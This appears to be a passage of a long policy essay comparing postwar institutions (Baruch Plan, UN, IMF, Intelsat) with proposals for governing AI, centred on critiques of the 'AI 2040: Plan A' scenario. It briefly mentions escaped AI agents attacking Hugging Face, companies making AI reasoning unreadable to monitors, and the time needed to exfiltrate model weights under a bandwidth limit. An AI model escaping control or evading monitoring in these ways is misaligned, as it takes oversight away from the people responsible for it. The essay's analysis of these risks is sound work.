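Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before settling the controls. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026) says the American offer must have looked to Moscow like intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise".

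The commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan couldn't work without them. Congress had meanwhile passed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

The order of events made an agreement harder, because Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up, for atomic matters, a veto it had secured only a year earlier. If the delegates in San Francisco had known about the bomb, they might have written a different rule for it, or failed to agree on a Charter at all.

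The Baruch Plan may never have had much chance. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he had good reason to distrust an authority in which the United States and its friends would have a majority. By Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, 1946 was a critical juncture for atomic control only if different choices could plausibly have led to a different result. In Soifer's terms, Hiroshima loosened the old constraints, but nothing then produced an agreement.

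Missing that chance didn't rule out every later one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, began inspecting civilian nuclear programmes. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* describes the SALT agreements as somewhat encouraging, because they began to limit American and Soviet missiles in 1972 and prepared the way for later reductions. But the later agreements had to deal with a much bigger problem. The United States had about nine atomic bombs when Baruch spoke, and the two countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads at their peak in the 1980s.

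### Whether the settlement or the power behind it lasted

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, think Ikenberry gives institutions too much credit. In their view, the postwar order lasted because the United States stayed strong, and the order's rules would have changed if the United States had weakened.

Trachtenberg argues from a detailed history that Roosevelt and Truman didn't set out to build an order of liberal democracies and were willing to let the Soviet Union dominate the areas its army held. He attributes the peace to an eventual understanding with Moscow, based on respect for its power and interests. Glaser (2019) raises the related problem that the idea of a liberal order covers only relations among its members. Even if NATO fully explained why France and West Germany stayed at peace, it wouldn't by itself explain why the United States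 and the Soviet Union did.

There is also evidence that institutions do little to restrain the strongest country. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises much of Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions effectively limit that country's power. Two years later, the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, reassesses his argument in light of that war and other events.

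Trachtenberg's economic evidence is weaker. He notes that world trade, measured as imports plus exports as a share of output, rose only from 22.45% to 23.75% during the 1960s, when fixed exchange rates were working, and reached 61.49% in 2008, long after they had ended. This is a good reason to doubt that fixed rates were essential to trade. But governments had also been cutting tariffs under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was part of the same postwar settlement. Container ships and higher oil prices also raised the figure.

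A fairer test of the realists' claim is what happened to a rule after its beneficiaries lost power. Britain and France are much weaker relative to other countries than in 1945, and India now has far more people than both combined. If permanent seats on the Security Council reflected power, at least one of the two would probably have been replaced by now. Both still hold their seats, which is good evidence that a settlement can outlast the conditions that produced it.

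Realists can reply that the seats survive because they hinder stronger countries so little. Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since 1989, and a government that can't get its way in the Council can often act outside it.

The IMF's members changed its rules in a way that preserved the American veto over amendments, as realists would expect. Amending the rules once required 80% of the votes, so the United States could block a change as long as it had more than 20%. As its share fell towards that level in the 1970s, members raised the requirement to 85%. The American share is now about 16.5%, which is still enough for a veto.

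Fixed exchange rates ended when the country at the centre of the system no longer wanted to support them. The IMF took on other work, such as lending to governments in financial crises. In several of these cases, the founders' choice of who would have a say lasted longer than their choice of policy. This gives some support to concerns about who will control AI's institutions, though holding a council seat for 80 years is far short of controlling the future permanently.

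### The settlement that failed, and the ones people forget

The negotiators of 1919 had an opportunity much like the one in 1945. Four empires had collapsed or were collapsing, and the winners met in Paris and produced the Treaty of Versailles in just over five months. The US Senate refused to ratify it, so the United States never joined the League of Nations. Germany's reparations effectively ended in 1932. Hitler openly rejected the treaty's limits on the German army in 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland the next year.

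The main provisions meant to contain Germany lasted 17 years at most, which suggests that a short period in which everything seems possible isn't enough to fix a long one. Roberts adds that the United States had demobilised most of its military strength before the talks had properly begun. It could propose a new order, but it lacked the troops in Europe and the votes in the Senate to sustain one.

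Some less famous parts of the same settlement have lasted. The International Labour Organization, which the Versailles treaty created, still exists. Italy still holds South Tyrol, which it received from Austria under the Treaty of Saint-Germain. Roberts complains that Ikenberry's book doesn't mention that treaty, or those with Bulgaria, Hungary and the Ottoman Empire. He also asks why it leaves out the congresses of 1856 and 1878, which helped contain disputes over the Ottoman Empire for decades.

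Choosing famous cases can make settlements look more durable than they are. Suppose governments set up 100 institutions, and each has a 3% chance of collapsing in any year, however well it was designed. After 80 years, about nine will be left. A historian who studied only those nine might conclude that they lasted because of good design rather than luck.

Many institutions of the 1940s are now largely forgotten. Fifty-three countries signed the charter of the International Trade Organization in 1948, but it never came into force. The four Allies set up a council to govern Germany, and the Soviet representative walked out within three years. The UN Charter required members to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" on the forces they would make available to the Security Council, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2026) reports that they have not concluded any.

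Luck is only part of why some rules survive. A rule whose beneficiaries can veto any change to it is clearly harder to remove than an exchange rate that one president can abandon. But the Security Council alone is a poor basis for estimating how durable AI's founding institutions will be.

### A settlement with a date for renegotiation

Founders can choose to settle less, as Intelsat's did when they started the satellite network under interim agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the United States wanted a global system in the early 1960s partly to win support abroad in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In 1962, Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed the interim agreements in 1964.

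The agreements gave COMSAT 61% of the votes. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. COMSAT would therefore keep at least 0.83 × 61%, or 50.6%, still a majority. In return, the members would start negotiating permanent arrangements in 1969.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40% of the votes on the governing board and began to transfer management away from COMSAT. The United States accepted this even though the interim terms, which gave it a majority, would have stayed in force if the talks had failed.

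A date in a treaty doesn't guarantee such a result. The UN Charter also provided for a review, as a concession to countries that disliked the veto. The General Assembly considered whether to hold a review conference in 1955, as the Charter required. Members agreed in principle to hold one and appointed a committee to choose the time, but they have never held it. Any changes would also have needed the permanent members' approval.

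The United States had reasons to make concessions over Intelsat. A global network is worth more with more countries in it, and a disappointed Europe could have built its own satellites. COMSAT's majority also gave it power only over satellites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat to design a joint project that avoids locking in major decisions where possible. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI and is meant to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. But the Intelsat example is weakest in the most dangerous case, where the project develops AGI before its terms are renegotiated. Whoever controlled the AI might then no longer need the other members. The partners would have to divide control of the AI from the start, because a right to ask for it later might be useless.

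### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, are among those who call AI a critical juncture, but they use the term differently from Capoccia and Kelemen. They take it from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who use the Black Death as an example of a shock that turned a small existing difference in institutions into a very large one. The plague made labour scarce across Europe. Workers in the west gained power, while lords in the east were strong enough to hold wages down and tighten serfdom.

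If AI affects countries as the plague did, a country's existing institutions may matter more than its leaders' decisions during the transition. Nagar and Eaves expect countries to diverge most if AI improves quickly and stays concentrated in a few places. But they think governments can improve their chances, for example by learning what AI can do before they have to regulate it.

Other writers call AI a "constitutional moment", the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's term for periods such as the New Deal, when he thinks Americans changed the meaning of their constitution without formally amending the relevant parts. Such a moment can last many years, and nobody has to convene it. People looking for an AI equivalent of the 1945 San Francisco conference might therefore find that companies, courts and ministries had already changed the basic rules through ordinary decisions.

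The Baruch Plan attracts people who want international control of AI. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. In the early 1970s, as the United States prepared for a second round of missile talks with Moscow, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* had already reviewed the plan's failure for guidance.

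The Bretton Woods conference reached agreement in three weeks partly because officials arrived with detailed drafts. Keynes had written his first proposals before the United States entered the war. The American government had no comparable plan for controlling atomic energy when it bombed Hiroshima, and took seven months to produce one. People who want an agreement on AI can apply this lesson by writing and testing the text before a crisis makes it urgent.

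A crisis might also make governments willing to consider it. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes the argument that proposals that normally seem naive can become official policy if a technology is disruptive enough and international politics is already in upheaval. People in 1946 knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but there has been no comparable demonstration of the harm AI could do. The escaped agents that attacked Hugging Face in August 2026 hurt nobody.

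The most serious problem with the comparison is that the postwar settlements followed a clear victory, while the AI competition has no winner yet. In 1945, Germany and Japan had surrendered unconditionally, American troops occupied Japan, and the Allies could largely dictate the new political systems there. The United States and China are still competing, and neither can write the other's constitution. One advantage of this uncertainty is that each country has a reason to accept limits on the winner, since it might lose. But nobody has the authority to impose a settlement that MacArthur had in Japan.

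Negotiators would also have less time with AI. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Baruch's commission took six and a half months to reach its main vote. An AI agreement that took as long to negotiate could be out of date before anyone signed it, unless it covered future models as well as existing ones.

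Chesterman argues that AI is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which require specific materials, are expensive to build, and are hard to hide. This is true of a model's weights, which fit on ordinary storage devices, but less true of the computing power needed to train and run the strongest models. Some draft treaties would therefore have inspectors count chips.

Governments and companies have begun founding institutions. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, reports that China and 28 other countries created a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. The heads of three American companies had recently published their own proposals. Dario Amodei wanted compulsory tests modelled on aviation safety, Demis Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body, and Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum modelled on the IAEA. Görgen, an adviser to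 a Brazilian ministry, objects that no legislature had voted on the American arrangements. Like the smaller delegations at San Francisco, many countries could be left to choose between accepting the rules and staying outside.

In 1946, the American government owned every atomic bomb in the world, so Baruch could offer to give them up. The leading American AI models, however, belong to private companies. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that one index counted in 2022. Governments can take power back from companies, as Britain did in 1858 when it took control of India from the East India Company after a rebellion, but he sees no appetite for doing this to AI companies. An American president who wanted to offer to put AI under international control would first need government ownership of the models or new laws.

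## The strategic questions that pictures of the end state leave out

Even a president with that power would have to decide what sort of future the control was meant to protect. The 2026 survey *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the futures people have proposed into five groups:

- AI makes everyone so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperating pays better than fighting.
- Communities with different values live side by side, and anyone can leave.
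- Humanity stops at a safe intermediate state, such as viatopia, before committing itself to anything permanent.
- AI systems take most of the universe and agree to leave people a part of it.
- AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then acts on that.

People could combine these. Once they had reached a safe stopping point, they might let communities live as they chose while deciding what to aim for, and later settle for a share of the universe.

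The survey's main criticism is that such visions tend to lack a theory of transition. They describe a settled society but skip the years before it, when AI is already speeding up AI research, countries don't yet have good ways to cooperate, and nobody knows who will end up in charge. Leaders of AI companies usually describe success as cured diseases, cheap energy and better education. Most of the visions assume these benefits, which don't determine who governs afterwards.

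Some visions describe a destination, such as a bargain that gives people a fixed part of the universe. Others describe a process, which the survey calls a "generator". The freedom to leave your community is a process because it doesn't determine what communities people will build. The difference matters most for lock-in. Someone who wants a particular destination may be glad to close off the alternatives, but someone who wants a process has to keep them open.

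People who choose a process rather than an end state still have to work out how to get there. A right to leave is worth little unless something stronger than your ruler protects it, and nobody could leave the reach of that protector. Somebody would have to set it up, probably during the transition. A ruler might also create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go, so the protector would need some authority over what kinds of minds people may make.

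The survey is one person's reading of the field, with mentoring from Rose Hadshar and comments from 15 other people. It draws almost entirely on writers in AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist movement and analytic philosophy. It doesn't count how many visions lack a route, so it can't show how common the gap is. It also can't show that visions with a route are more likely to come true.

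### One dividend, seven questions

One end state that is easy to picture is a country of 100 million people that earns $3 trillion a year from AI and pays every citizen an equal dividend of $30,000.

The country could get there through a presidential fund or through citizens' trusts, with exactly the same payments. In the first case, AI replaces most workers, the president declares an emergency and takes over the leading AI company, and its profits fund the payments. In the second, the legislature acts while most people still have jobs. It gives the country's data centres to ten regional trusts with elected boards, which rent them to AI companies, pool the rent and share it out.

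| Question | Presidential fund | Citizens' trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and with what mandate? | The president, under emergency powers | The legislature, after an election fought on the issue |
| What do people secure before AI outstrips their bargaining power? | Nothing | Ownership of the data centres |
| In what order do things happen? | Jobs go, then payments start | Ownership changes hands, then jobs go |
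| What stops a rush for position? | Nothing | A ban on moving chips abroad while the law is under debate |
| What do people give up? | Checks on the president | Two years of payments while the legislature works |
| Who enforces the arrangement? | Officials and AI that answer to the president | Courts, and police who obey them |
| What happens if a step fails? | All payments stop | Payments fall by a tenth for each trust that fails |

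The mandate matters because a president who can create a dividend by order can usually cancel it the same way. Cancelling the trusts' dividend would take another vote in the legislature, which its members would have to defend to the people losing the money.

People can bargain only while somebody needs something from them. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* expects human labour to become worthless soon after AGI. Suppose workers threaten to strike until the owners of AI agree to pay a dividend that would cost them 30% of everything the country produces. If people do 60% of the work, a strike stops production worth twice the dividend. Once people do less than 30% of the work, the owners lose less by letting the strike go on. Voters might still secure the dividend, but only if whoever controls the AI respects elections.

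The order in which measures are adopted can matter even when the measures themselves are the same. People who already live on the president's money may not dare to demand ownership of the data centres, because the president could stop the money while they argued. Order also matters to Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says he would like AI companies to automate other jobs before their own. They are doing the opposite, which means AI research could speed up before the public has much experience of what AI does.

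Drexler's worry about a last scramble applies inside a country too. If the law gives the trusts whatever data centres exist on 1 January, companies have a strong incentive to ship their chips abroad in December. If emergency powers go to whoever is president when most of the jobs disappear, the election before that will have unusually high stakes. Equal payments don't stop the scramble, because one group's control of the fund comes at the expense of everyone else's.

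People can estimate the cost of delay. A 30-year-old who would otherwise draw the dividend for 50 years loses $60,000 if the legislature spends two years on the trusts. If the presidential fund has an even chance of lasting the full 50 years and otherwise collapses at once, it is worth $750,000 on average. The trusts would pay $1.44 million over the remaining 48 years, so waiting is worthwhile if they have more than a 52% chance of lasting, which is only slightly better than the fund's chance. This estimate leaves out people who die during the delay.

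Splitting the assets makes failures smaller but more frequent. If any one fund has a 5% chance of failing in a decade, citizens with a single fund have a 5% chance of losing everything. With ten independent trusts, they have a 40% chance of losing at least one, so there will be more scandals, but each failure costs a citizen $3,000 a year instead of $30,000. A hostile government could still target all ten at once.

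All these differences could disappear if the police and the courts run on AI that puts the president's orders above the law. The trusts would then be unable to enforce their ownership of the data centres, and the president could stop either dividend in an afternoon, instead of only the first.

### A route with dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to describe a whole route through the AI transition. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a forecast and ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *Plan A*'s year-by-year scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040.

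Kokotajlo described the scenario's early years on a Lawfare podcast in August. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes what follows. The United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. From the early 2030s they let companies train stronger models, raising the limit on capability equally and simultaneously in both countries. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when AIs reach the level of the best human experts, and they put millions or billions of these AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, if they are very sure that alignment is solved, they give AI the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while people continue to run ordinary policy. Superintelligence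 comes soon afterwards.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as basically an arms control deal, which is an old and simple idea. Each side has its own reason to sign. China is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States is winning, but Kokotajlo argues that AI threatens its owner in ways nuclear weapons never did. A country's bombs are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't use them to become dictator at home.

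The authors don't want to wait much beyond 2040, because agreements like this break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a dangerous AI can be trained on a university's computers, inspectors won't be able to find every place that could train one.

The deal has to work even if each side tries its hardest to cheat. So the plan starts with chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. Inspectors at the factories follow every new chip to a licensed buyer. They trace existing chips through sales records and big data centres' electricity use. Nearly all the chips then go into data centres that both countries can audit. The authors think this would account for 98.5% of them.

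That leaves 1.5%, which they assume China has hidden and is using to build the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that this project would take more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. A reply defending the plan, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, puts the hidden project's computing power at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, is more doubtful. The estimates depend heavily on how much computing power a secret project would need, which is only a plausible guess.

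The scenario also has companies publish almost all their AI research. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would keep model weights secret at research data centres but make nearly everything else there public, including code and records of what the AIs were thinking, and would let anyone pay to run experiments. The authors estimate that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers had to live inside sealed sites. They still prefer openness because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials who can't share what they know have to take technical advice from the companies they regulate. Academics, rival firms and judges can check the evidence if it is public.

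The plan also uses openness to discourage companies from racing for an advantage. Researchers mostly agree that being able to read an AI's reasoning helps safety, but each company has a motive to try methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a rival does so first. If every discovery became public immediately, a company that tried these methods would make its models harder to monitor without gaining a lead.

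To protect the weights, a research data centre would be allowed to send out only about a megabyte of data a second. At that speed, stealing Kimi K3's weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, would take 32 days if nothing else used the line, rather than the decades that Astral Codex Ten reports. For models of that size, the limit works only if someone notices the theft within a few weeks. A public database would hold a copy of everything sent out, which people could search.

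### Keeping the way back open

Kokotajlo lists reversibility as one of the plan's four principles, along with buying time, openness and spreading AI widely. He worries that the world will keep building chips during the slowdown, and that if the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. He therefore wants both countries to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal, so that a collapse would put everyone back roughly where they started.

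Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out what happens if they don't. Total computing power would be about 100 times as great by 2033 as when the pause began, and 10,000 times as great by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast if the pause collapsed in 2033. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so what would have taken a year could take 15 hours.

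Destroying most of the new data centres wouldn't be enough. If the two countries destroyed 99% of the computing power that existed in 2040, they would still have 100 times as much as in 2030, and the explosion would still be 25 times as fast. To return to the 2030 level, they would have to destroy 99.99%.

*Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may matter less than what people know about alignment when the explosion begins, and that they would know more in 2040 than in 2030. This is a good point if the research has gone well, but a weaker one if the deal collapsed because the research had stalled and somebody lost patience.

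The scenario has its own citizens' dividend, which runs into the same difficulty. Governments would limit how many robots and AI chips each country could build, then sell permits and pay out the proceeds. The review quotes a limit of 80 million American robots in 2032, with permits at about $200,000 each. If 60 million of those permits were new that year, they would raise $12 trillion, or roughly $35,000 per American. Accounts of the scenario put the first payments at $25,000 to $45,000 a year, which is consistent with that estimate. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036.

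If either country left the deal, both would be supposed to destroy the new data centres, which would end this dividend and take away much of what people were living on. A Chinese leader could therefore wreck most Americans' incomes by walking out. An American president who had promised to destroy the data centres would have 92% of the population begging to keep them, and Chinese leaders would know it. Each year that the dividend succeeded, the threat to destroy the data centres, which is supposed to hold the deal together, would become less credible.

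Parts of the plan can't be undone. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, and once AI has the final say over the nuclear weapons, people can take it back only if the AI agrees.

### Half a deal

The scenario covers how the two governments would monitor each other in far more detail than how they would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the idea of public AI science but objects that the plan contains only half of a deal because it has no actual decision procedures. Suppose China wants to raise the limit on capability in March and the United States wants to wait for better evidence of safety. Perfect inspections would show both governments that nobody had cheated, but wouldn't settle whether to raise the limit.

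Kokotajlo would probably answer that the two governments would keep talking. He compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. The comparison helps show how countries that distrust each other can work together. But those two countries were fighting a common enemy, and their alliance barely lasted beyond that enemy's defeat.

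Limits on robots may be even harder to agree on than limits on AI. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that a per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the United States, while Americans would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two.

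Other objections concern domestic politics. One commenter on the announcement thinks the scenario assumes that by 2028 American politicians will see AI as its authors do, as a race to superintelligence that can't be separated from relations with China. Most politicians see these as two different subjects. The commenter also asks why the government never takes over the AI companies, given that many voters dislike them and the law offers ways to do it. Officials who believed superintelligence was close and that dangerous might not leave it in private hands. Nationalisation would change the answer to nearly every question about the dividend, including who could stop it.

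Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend", although it has foreign governments act in their own interests. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world takes this route and avoids total catastrophe.

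So the plan largely answers who would enforce a deal, what would stop a rush, and what would happen if a step failed. It mostly assumes the political will exists, leaving largely open who would choose this plan and why. AI is supposed to help build that will later by giving voters and politicians forecasts they trust, but this can't help with the first agreement, which has to come before such AI exists.

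The detail is still useful. Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny", and says many plans turn out not to work once somebody writes out how they would go. It has already exposed a flaw in his own plan. He now regrets that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, and thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Davidson could find the problem with spare computing power only because the scenario gave numbers rather than a general phrase like "shared abundance".

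Political will can also appear quickly. Soon after *Plan A* came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, and Kokotajlo says OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Astral Codex Ten cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, *Plan A* doesn't need to explain where the will comes from, but it does need to be finished before the will appears, as Keynes's plan was before Bretton Woods.

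### Routes that ask less of presidents

Nora Ammann's *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* looks for a route made of smaller steps that doesn't begin with a treaty. The survey of positive visions describes how such a route might hold together. People who cooperate form coalitions and build up their defences until attackers would lose more than they gain. Cooperation then spreads without a founding agreement, and nobody needs a mandate to start. But the coalitions need defence to take fewer resources than attack, and the survey finds little about what happens when two of them want the same thing, such as a holy site, which they can't divide even if everyone becomes richer.

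The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* offers two scenarios. In the tool AI pathway, people build systems that calculate and advise but don't act on their own, so people still make the decisions. In the d/acc pathway, they speed up the development of defensive and decentralised technology to keep it ahead of dangerous technology. Both would spread power more widely than Plan A does in its first years, when two governments control almost all the chips.

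Gradual routes are weakest at dealing with the race for advantage. Companies already sell AI agents, so the tool AI pathway now requires persuading them to give up a profitable product, and a firm that refused would gain customers from those that agreed. Plan A uses inspectors to address this problem. A gradual route either depends on incentives changing by themselves or needs inspectors too, which raises the question of who would send them. Someone who doubts that Washington and Beijing will ever agree might still prefer the gradual route, because part of it is useful even if the rest never happens, while a partial chip treaty is worth much less.

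### Leaving the route to somebody else

People who describe end states can fairly reply that they did not set out to design a treaty. Bostrom set the route aside on purpose. A philosopher who can explain what makes a life of leisure worth living may know nothing about tracing chips, and would probably handle the subject badly. Descriptions of end states also go out of date more slowly than descriptions of routes. Kokotajlo changed his mind about the order of events within a month of publication, while the arguments for and against an equal dividend are much the same whichever country regulates first.

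Some useful work doesn't require choosing a vision. The survey suggests that better tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking whether promises are kept would help with nearly all of the visions.

Pictures of the end state can leave out the strategic questions only if someone else works on them. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) reports an organiser's fear that the event would make it look as though experts were calmly handling the situation, when there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". A few plans now exist, but no government backs any of them.

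The two halves also have to fit together. People who describe end states could easily help by saying what any route to the dividend has to deliver, even if they don't say how to reach it. For example, changing "an equal dividend" to "an equal dividend that no single official can stop" rules out the presidential fund.
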